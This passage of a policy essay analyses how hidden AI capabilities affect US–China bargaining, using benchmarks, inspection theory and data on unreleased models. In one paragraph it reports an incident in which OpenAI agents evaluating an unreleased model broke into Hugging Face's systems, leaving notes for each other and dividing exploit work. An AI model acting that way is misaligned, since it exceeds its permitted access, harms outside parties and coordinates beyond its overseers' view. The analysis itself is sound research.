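so W is 0.072. This is less than d, and B can make an offer every month that any possible A would accept. More generally, if B's learning removes a share s of W each month and hidden progress adds u, W settles at u/s. Bargaining can go on without a breakdown if

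u ≤ s × d.

If B removed only a quarter of W each month, W would settle at 0.144 and the risk of failure in any month would be about 31 percent. The result would be the same if B still halved W but A's monthly gain could be anything from 0 to 0.08. Infrequent talks would be worse. If the two governments met only every six months and B learned nothing in between, each gap would add 0.216 to W, and W would settle at 0.43 even if B halved it at every meeting.

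The objection that learning never catches up therefore holds only at some speeds. B learns slowly from refusals alone. In the two-month example, a refusal cut W by a little over a quarter and left both sides without a deal for a month. For screening to keep pace with AI development, B probably also needs a source of information that delays a deal less.

### What public tests reveal

The most obvious evidence of a rival's capabilities is the models that its companies sell or give away. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Strong models soon answer nearly everything on any one benchmark correctly, which makes it less useful for comparing them, but a combined score can keep rising as harder tests replace easier ones.

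The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, also combines benchmarks, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model i has an unknown capability θᵢ, and every task j has an unknown difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

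A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty matches its capability, a better chance on easier tasks, and a worse one on harder tasks. CAISI estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Each additional 200 points on its published scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. At those scores, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

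Epoch AI converts scores into a lead in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding when the best American model last scored at or below that level. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Epoch AI has more recently estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so this comparison overlaps heavily with the one between Chinese and American models. From January to late May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This estimate treats an open model as having caught up when it is no longer clearly worse than the older closed model. If it must score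 higher, the lag is six months.

Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the size of the gap depended on the benchmarks used. On those DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, chosen in advance and including some non-public tests, it was about eight months behind. It scored 90 percent on a well-known set of science questions, against 96 percent for GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 percent, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

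Cyberattack is one of the abilities an adversary would care about most. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of open and closed models' cyber abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. It cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on a separate cyber index, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading the open models.

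These estimates are close enough to bargain on. If B can place A's lead between four and eight months, and each month is worth 0.02 as in the example, W is only 0.072. Other published estimates in 2026 were much further apart. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks in a headline. It cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. A government that took seriously every figure from two weeks to nine months would face a W of about 0.15 and a 35 percent risk of failure.

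The two reports on Kimi K3 don't deserve equal weight, because they rest on different tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models at designing web pages and other user interfaces. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing centres published a week after K3's release, tested its cyber skills. On a simulated corporate network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In a test with 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the American models ran code of their choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. A negotiator worried about cyberattacks would have had little reason to revise their estimate of the balance much that week.

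Gaps stated as percentages are even harder to use. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a June 2026 estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence of 6 percent, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. Such numbers shrink when every model nears the top of a test, even if the models still differ widely on harder work. In CAISI's study, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks but was far behind on the private benchmarks.

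Testing also gives American negotiators a better view of released Chinese models than Chinese negotiators have of released American ones. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, choose its own settings, and repeat one of DeepSeek's published results to check for errors. The United States is ahead, but Chinese testers cannot examine its best models this way because those models are closed.

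These comparisons cover only released models. Epoch gives this as the other reason its estimate may be too low, since leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. The scores are therefore a lower limit on a country's capabilities. Defenders of the hopeful view reply that companies need revenue and cannot hold back a good model for long, and that the number of chips a laboratory owns gives a rough check on what it could have trained.

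Bargaining also depends on whether the hidden part is predictable. If America's best private models were always three months ahead of its public ones, China could add three months to every estimate, and W would not change. A private lead that might be anywhere from zero to ten months would bring back the original 44 percent, however good the public tests were.

### What a lead is worth between nuclear powers

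These calculations all assume that each month of AI progress raises A's chance of getting its way by 0.02. James Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the theory, doubts that AI will shift the military balance between nuclear-armed states that much. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even AGI would leave such states able to destroy each other's cities.

To escape that condition, a state would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either reliable. A surprise attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. The defender can also add decoys,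 move weapons at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack might disable those systems for a time, but it would leave the weapons in place.

A rival could also try to get around a near-perfect missile defence by building missiles that change course unpredictably, or by delivering bombs by underwater drone or smuggling. Fearon points out that Russia, worried about American missile defences, has already been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. He accepts that AI with something like mind control over a rival's officers would change everything, but sees little use in planning around imagined powers whose limits nobody can establish.

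Fearon describes a major war without nuclear weapons as a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the issue. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons protect it well against invasion. America has a far larger arsenal but hasn't been able to use it to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

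Nuclear weapons weaken the link between AI capability and p in the bargaining model. Suppose they reduce the value of a month's progress from 0.02 to 0.005. With ten hidden months, W would then be only 10 × 0.005 × 0.9, or 0.045, which is less than half of d. A would have to hide more than 22 months of progress to endanger the deal. The risk of nuclear war may also make a breakdown more costly. If d rose to 0.3, hiding ten months of progress would not endanger the deal even at the original 0.02 a month, because W would be 0.14.

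This argument is strong when applied to conquest and national survival, but much of what the United States and China would bargain over is less vital. Fearon allows that AI could help a state seize or defend territory that its nuclear-armed opponent considers marginal. He also says better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. If one side could repair all the flaws in its own networks and cripple its rival's military communications, it might gain a large temporary advantage. He expects delays between conceiving a weapon and fielding it, which would give the other side time to respond. But software needs less factory time than drones or missiles, so those delays offer less protection against a secret cyber model.

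Nuclear weapons also don't stop a state from leaving an AI agreement and racing ahead for economic gain. If p includes those gains, a month of progress may still be worth a lot. In a nuclear auction, each side has to guess how much risk the other will accept. Each side's willingness to take risks is also private information that its leaders have reason to exaggerate, although better secrecy about AI models would not necessarily make the guessing harder.

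Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. A government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike may attack the rival's AI projects to prevent one, even if such a strike is technically impossible. W measures B's beliefs, so Fearon's argument reduces W only if B's leaders accept the argument. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but he too worries about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

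Beliefs about AI can change faster than the technology. According to Axios, American leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The release of K3 unsettled them overnight, although Chinese models had been improving for years and K3 was still well behind in cyberattack capability. An unsettled government might demand new terms, or take precautions that its rival sees as hostile, before the testers have finished their work.

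Mueller discusses several ways to stop a frightened rival from attacking. A state can reassure the rival by being more open or offering to share technology. It can threaten to retaliate, though this is difficult when the attack is covert and nobody can prove who did it. It can also harden and hide its AI facilities. Hiding them might make an attack less likely to succeed, but would also remove some of the evidence that could have calmed the rival.

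## The view that disclosure costs too much or would not be enough

If hidden capability can wreck a deal, the obvious remedy is for A to show B what it has. One objection is that this would be dangerous for A, because inspectors who confirm that A is keeping an agreement may also learn how to attack A. Another is that disclosure would leave B's main problem unsolved. Even if B knew everything about A's current models, it would still have no assurance about what A would do once A was much stronger.

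### Inspections that help an attacker

An arms race wastes resources much as a war does, yet states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it. The difficulty is that the rival would learn more from the inspection than whether the state is arming.

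In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to prevent it. Call them A and B as before. B offers A better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches A cheating. B can always spy, and A can improve B's view by admitting inspectors. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

- B must be likely enough to notice cheating that A does not try it.
- Inspections must not give B such a military advantage that it would rather attack than keep the agreement.

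These conditions can conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that A and B divide benefits worth 100 over the whole future, and that a war would destroy 10 of that. That 10 is also the most B can offer A as a reward for restraint. A would spend 1 a month on its secret project, which would have a 10 percent chance of success each month. Success would add 50 to what A could expect from a war. A month of cheating is then worth 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4, to A.

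Cheating also puts the reward at risk. A loses it if the project succeeds, because B then sees the new capability, and also if the project fails that month but B notices the attempt. If B notices with probability t, A stays honest as long as

(0.1 + 0.9t) × 10 ≥ 4,

so B must notice at least a third of the failed attempts. If the project had a 20 percent chance of success each month, B would have to notice seven in eight.

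Suppose that B's spies notice only one in ten of A's attempts to arm, so an agreement needs inspectors. Keeping the peace saves 10, but A can threaten to expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth 4 to it, so B can keep at most 6 of the saving. If inspections add more than 6 to what B could expect from a war, B gains more by attacking. An agreement could therefore last if the inspectors noticed 40 percent of attempts and added 4 to B's prospects in a war. If the same inspectors added 8, it would fail, even though both states would prefer an agreement to a war.

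Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections did not also reveal information B could exploit, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the new weapon. A could allow enough inspection that B would almost certainly notice any cheating. In their account, the root problem is that B cannot commit itself not to exploit what its inspectors learn. A therefore keeps them out, and this secrecy leaves B unsure whether A is cheating.

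Coe and Vaynman see this trade-off in Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help organise a coup. Without full inspections, American intelligence agencies could not tell that the programmes had stopped. Iraq had hidden its work so well in the past that the agencies were not reassured by a lack of evidence, and in 2002 they concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that the programmes were continuing. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the great-power arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with the Iraqi case, those arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

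### Why AI may be harder to inspect than nuclear power

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two features. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets inspectors would see.

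| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants need close inspection because the equipment that makes fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb. But inspecting a plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany negotiated over inspections in 1967, its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspections for industrial espionage. They did not expect wider military harm, and they saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

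Vaynman and Volpe place AI with cyber weapons and satellites in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. The same model might plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army. To tell which, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose commercial and military secrets well outside the scope of the agreement. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they conclude that an AI agency modelled on the international nuclear inspectorate would fail.

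They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable. Its members might have to put a digital watermark in military systems, run them on separate hardware, and make the systems' decisions easier for people to check. States that refused would lose access to the members' military AI technology. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from major markets. There is some precedent for making a technology easier to recognise. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos, which looked nothing like satellite launch sites.

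However, a cartel would help least where hidden capability is most dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe say it could work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long and cheating brought only a limited gain. They expect commercial pressure to keep most breakthroughs public. If they are right, B's uncertainty is already fairly small. If not, B would learn little from a watermark on A's military systems about an unreleased general model that a company was using for research, and B needs to know about that model to estimate p.

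Their earlier article suggests regulating behaviour instead. Two governments could agree not to attack each other's power grids, for instance, without agreeing on who may own which model. Neither would need to inspect the other's laboratories, but each could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Such a rule also would not help B judge how much to concede.

### Secrets that lose their value

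Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study military capabilities that may stop working once a rival learns of them, like A's knowledge of flaws in B's networks. They argue that states sometimes reveal such capabilities, and are more willing to when they have other ways to achieve the same effect and when the rival would struggle to respond.

The United States first concealed and later revealed its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, as Austin Long described in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s it kept its tracking methods secret because they gave it a warning of war that it could not easily get elsewhere, and because it thought the Soviet Union could counter them without much trouble. Then a spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and moved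 its submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the capability, and admirals discussed it openly before Congress. They did so because they believed the Soviet Union would find it very hard to build quieter submarines, however much it knew.

The same reasoning suggests that A would hide a particular software flaw but might reveal a general ability to find flaws. Suppose one flaw raises A's chance of winning by 0.1, which is worth 0.09 a month in a deal. If B needs a year to replace the faulty equipment, A can reveal the flaw and collect about 1.08 in concessions before its advantage ends. If B can fix the flaw in a day, A collects almost nothing and loses the use of the flaw. A has less to lose by revealing that it owns a model that keeps finding new flaws, because B cannot repair them all in advance, although B may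 then try harder to steal the model.

Long added that revealing a secret is worthwhile only if the state can lock in what it gains. A rival might back down in a crisis, fix its weakness, and return to the dispute two years later. This is a problem for step-by-step renegotiation, in which nothing is locked in for more than a month. B would concede 0.09 and take it back once it had repaired the flaw.

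### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state may be able to disclose a capability only in part. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked, while apparently feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had still found no Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), a review of a later article by Green and Long, makes the general point that a state can display what a weapon does and keep the technical data secret. Inspections can also be partial. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, but only for a set period, and technical methods can limit what an inspection of AI systems reveals.

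In the ten-month example, a small disclosure could eliminate the 44 percent risk of failure. Suppose that A can take a test, run by someone both states trust, that shows only whether its lead exceeds five months. If A passes, B knows that the least A will accept is between 0.54 and 0.63. If A fails or declines, B can infer that it is between 0.45 and 0.54. Either way W is 0.09, which is less than d, so B makes an offer that A is sure to accept, without having learned anything about how A's model works.

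This assumes that taking the test does A no harm. If A had a ten-month lead, it would get 0.63 after passing, which is exactly what it could expect from fighting. If the test also exposed anything useful to B, A would rather not take it. B could then no longer treat declining the test as a sign of weakness, because a very strong A might also decline.

The test also has to be accurate. *Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) shows that a few unreliable signals about relative strength can make war more likely than no signals. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to have no lead or a four-month lead, so the least A will accept is either 0.45 or 0.522. Without more information, B does best to offer 0.522, which carries no risk of war. Then a test that is right 70 percent of the time indicates that A has no lead. B cuts its estimate of the chance of a lead from 50 to 30 percent and lowers its offer to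 0.45. If the test is wrong, A refuses. Across all possible results, the test raises the risk of war from zero to 15 percent. If it were right 95 percent of the time, the risk would be 2.5 percent.

Partial disclosure can therefore avoid much of the danger inspections pose, but B has to be able to rely on it. The stealth deception worked because the Soviet Union believed false information. A rival that remembers such cases has good reason to doubt a demonstration A stages.

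### Wars that began as uncertainty fell

Even a perfect test would not help if A wants more than B is willing to give. Powell argues that this is why explanations based on private information are wrong about some wars. In the standard model, B always concedes if it knows what A will accept, so war happens only when B underestimates A.

Powell finds that this does not fit the start of the Second World War in Europe, which came as uncertainty about Hitler's aims was shrinking. Britain and France kept making concessions in the 1930s while they were unsure what he wanted. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became more confident that they understood him and less willing to concede. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

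Long civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance, because after a few years each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and tactics. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell thinks that cases like the 1930s combine private information with a commitment problem.

The combination can make openness dangerous. Suppose B sees a 20 percent chance that A is about to finish a system that would permanently raise p from 0.5 to 0.8. Otherwise, B expects p to stay at 0.5. Fighting now is worth 0.45 a month to B. Waiting is worth 0.28 if the system is real and 0.55 if it is not. The average is about 0.50, which is more than 0.45, so a patient B waits. If A then opens its laboratories, the risk of war rises from zero to 20 percent, because B will attack if it finds the system nearly finished.

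If B had begun with a 50 percent suspicion, waiting would have been worth only about 0.42, and B would have attacked without checking. Disclosure would then have halved the risk of an attack, because B would have called it off whenever it found nothing. So whether disclosure helps depends on how suspicious B already is and on what there is to disclose.

Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, reach a related result with a model that includes both private information and shifting power. In their model, what a state learns from fighting can prolong a war instead of ending it, because the state pursues larger aims as it becomes more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong.

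### Promises made before a large gain in power

Very advanced AI could make the commitment problem much worse. States usually keep agreements partly because others may cut off trade or refuse future cooperation with a state that breaks them. A state powerful enough to ignore everyone else would not have to worry about that. Even a spy who could tell B how good A's models are could not report how A's leaders would behave with power that nobody has ever had. B might gladly live beside a far stronger A that was certain to share its wealth and leave B alone, but without a guarantee, B may prefer to stop A first.

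Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals in this situation. They doubt that AI would necessarily bring such dominance, but think that fear of it could be enough to provoke an attack. They describe two difficulties. The "power shift" problem is that a signal that means a lot today may mean little after a large gain in power. For example, if AI made a country enormously richer, a fine that is huge by present standards might look trivial. The "type shift" problem is that a government's aims can change if its leaders lose office or become more aggressive as domination comes within reach.

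States often prove their intentions by making a sacrifice. Suppose a peaceful America would gain 10 from avoiding a preventive war, while an aggressive one would gain the same 10 and another 50 from dominating its rivals later. An aggressive America would then make any sacrifice that a peaceful one would, so rivals could not use the sacrifice to tell them apart. A government that broke a public promise might damage its reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would outweigh the gains from dominance, or that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival. They see more potential in a country leaving valuable assets with someone else and forfeiting them if it breaks its word, but the assets might have to be enormous.

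The strongest assurance would be to make domination impossible, for instance by building AI systems that always refuse to help with it. Developers cannot yet make refusals that reliable, and a model might help build a successor that did not refuse. Rivals would also have to check every powerful system they knew about and make sure there were no others. Patell and Guest think this might require invasive tracking of large amounts of compute across the United States.

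A hidden model would defeat such a guarantee even if every known model complied with it. Private information therefore remains an obstacle even when commitment is the larger problem, and the two problems can make each other worse. B cannot trust a promise it cannot check, and A will not allow checks if it cannot trust B with what they reveal.

The task may be easier than this hardest case suggests. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, and that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the chance of the outcome it fears at only one in eight. A modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack, and it might need to last only until the rival caught up. In the monthly example, if A's gains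 level off before they reach Powell's threshold, B needs no guarantee against domination. Its main difficulty is still finding out how far A has got.

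## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

The ten-month lead in the running example was an assumption. To estimate the real lead, a rival would need to know how long AI companies have their best models before outsiders can use them, and how much the companies gain from those models in that time. Companies publish little about either. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them. They thought a growing number might never be released, but acknowledged that the public knows little about internal use.

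### Why a model stays out of sight

Some models are unreleased only because the company is still testing them, adding safeguards or fixing faults before selling them. In the United States, a government review can now take up part of this time. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described a voluntary framework under which developers can give officials a model up to 30 days before release. During the review, the company's own staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model. A month of limited access adds less to a company's lead than a month in which every engineer uses the model, but a foreign observer could not easily tell which was happening.

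In other cases the company sells something weaker than what it has. It might use a technique called distillation to train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate its best one, and sell only the imitation. Or it might sell the full model with filters that block dangerous requests. When the British AISI tested the cyber skills of two leading models in July 2026, it turned off some of these filters. A rival that tested a filtered version could underestimate the underlying model even if it knew the version's exact release date. Companies can also run their models on a far larger scale than their customers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who loosely put the difference in computing power at 10,000 times.

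A company may also build a model only for its own use, for instance to run experiments or to write training data for later models. Such a model has no release date, and outsiders may never learn that it existed.

### Dated cases

The table gives the main cases for which rough dates are available. All are American.

| Model | Existed by | Outsiders knew of it by | The public could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
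| OpenAI's GPT-4 | September 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Months later at the earliest |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | Not at first; selected organisations from April 2026 |
| OpenAI model in the Hugging Face incident | Early May 2026 | Early August 2026 | Not by early August 2026 |
| Anthropic's internal mathematics and cryptography models | November 2026 | November and December 2026 | Not by early December 2026 |

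OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). A rival can learn from this how long OpenAI took to prepare a product, but not how far it was ahead of other companies. The model was still changing during those months. The figure is also old, from a time when OpenAI had fewer close competitors to hurry it.

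In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Outsiders learned of the result almost at once but could not test the model. GPT-5 went on sale in early August, while the olympiad model was to stay inside the company for months, according to Acharya and Delaney in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. They treat the two as different models, whereas Field and colleagues call the medal winner a version of GPT-5. A rival could therefore know the score and still be unsure how much of the ability was already on sale. It also could not infer from a mathematics contest how well the model would do at anything else.

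Anthropic, another leading American developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. It gave selected organisations access but did not put the model on general sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic published detailed test results, and reported a large leap in cyber ability, while it was still withholding the model. Anthropic says its staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. The company was therefore benefiting from the model before it was finished, so there is no obvious date from which to measure the delay.

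Just before the announcement, a rival that judged Anthropic by its public models would have been studying one only two months old. The rival would have missed more than a two-month gap suggests, because the AISI considered the April jump in cyber skills unusually large.

The Hugging Face incident revealed an unreleased OpenAI model to outsiders at a time OpenAI did not choose. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that in early August 2026, two OpenAI researchers traced the break-in to early May. Agents evaluating the unreleased model had been struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another, and eventually they shared partial exploits and divided up the work. The model stayed hidden for roughly three months. The figure is imprecise because OpenAI must have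 had the model before testing began, and some outsiders may have heard of it before August. The delay could have been longer without the break-in.

The most recent unreleased models are known through their results. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the results. Two days later Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old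 question in mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) also credits an internal model.

Anyone with the training can check a proof, so Anthropic could show what its models do without letting a rival use them. But publishing a proof only establishes that the ability existed by that date. It doesn't reveal how long Anthropic had been using the models, how many problems they had failed to solve, or how they would perform against a defended computer network. The startup's proof also shows that a model unavailable to the public can still be in use outside the company that made it.

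METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, is one of the few trusted outsiders that see more than released models. In early 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary, which would have somewhat reassured a rival that feared their general superiority. However, METR published its findings in May, and they described the models of February and March.

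The table omits any model that a company is still keeping secret. Six months is the longest delay for which it gives two firm dates, but longer delays may exist.

### Whether companies will keep their best models

A rival would most want to know about models that can do AI research, because they affect how fast everything else improves. Field and colleagues asked researchers whether companies would release such models. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 agreed to interviews, which took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

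Of the 20 respondents who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action, or that companies would sell weaker versions. On a looser count, 17 of all 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for their own use.

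The sample was small and not random. The researchers found some interviewees through recommendations and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The interviewees were predicting what companies would do with models that did not yet exist, and few of them are likely to make release decisions themselves. The study is better evidence about companies' motives than about how often they will withhold a model.

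Competition was the most common reason for withholding models, raised in 12 interviews, because selling a model that speeds up research also speeds up competitors' research. Ten interviewees mentioned scarce computing power, since chips cannot serve customers and run experiments at the same time. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Six interviewees raised the danger that others would copy or misuse the model.

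The main pressure to release models is financial, and it also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder argued that laboratories need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. Seven interviewees expected governments to step in if a company kept such a model to itself. Three doubted that secrets would last, because employees change jobs, spies steal, and other laboratories make the same discoveries.

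A company can partly reconcile these pressures by selling a weaker version to satisfy investors and keeping the strongest one for research. It can also boast about a model without releasing it, as OpenAI did in 2025 and Anthropic did in 2026. A foreign government then at least learns that the model exists, but the company chooses which abilities to boast about. A mathematical proof impresses investors and does little harm to reveal, unlike a list of unrepaired flaws in a rival's networks.

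Charnock and colleagues identify another reason for companies to stay silent. If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal models, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. The researchers think companies could avoid most of this harm by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. That would help a company's own government more than it would help a rival state.

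### How a hidden lead can grow

While a company withholds a model, its researchers can use it to build the next one, but researchers elsewhere have to work with older tools. If the model speeds up their work, the company's lead grows during the delay, and a rival that measures the lead only by the length of the delay will underestimate it.

Anthropic says its engineers were each contributing about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Its paper *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, making a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026.

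Speeding up code is a narrow task with a clear measure of success. Claude improved less at deciding what to try next, which is more central to research. Anthropic compared the model's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

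In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so it would be too high if they overrated their own kind of work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look impressive. Tom's Hardware noted that the company published its earlier measurements days after filing to go public.

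The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast.

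That ratio depends on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny explained in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to public tests than other companies. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. The tests mostly consist of well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

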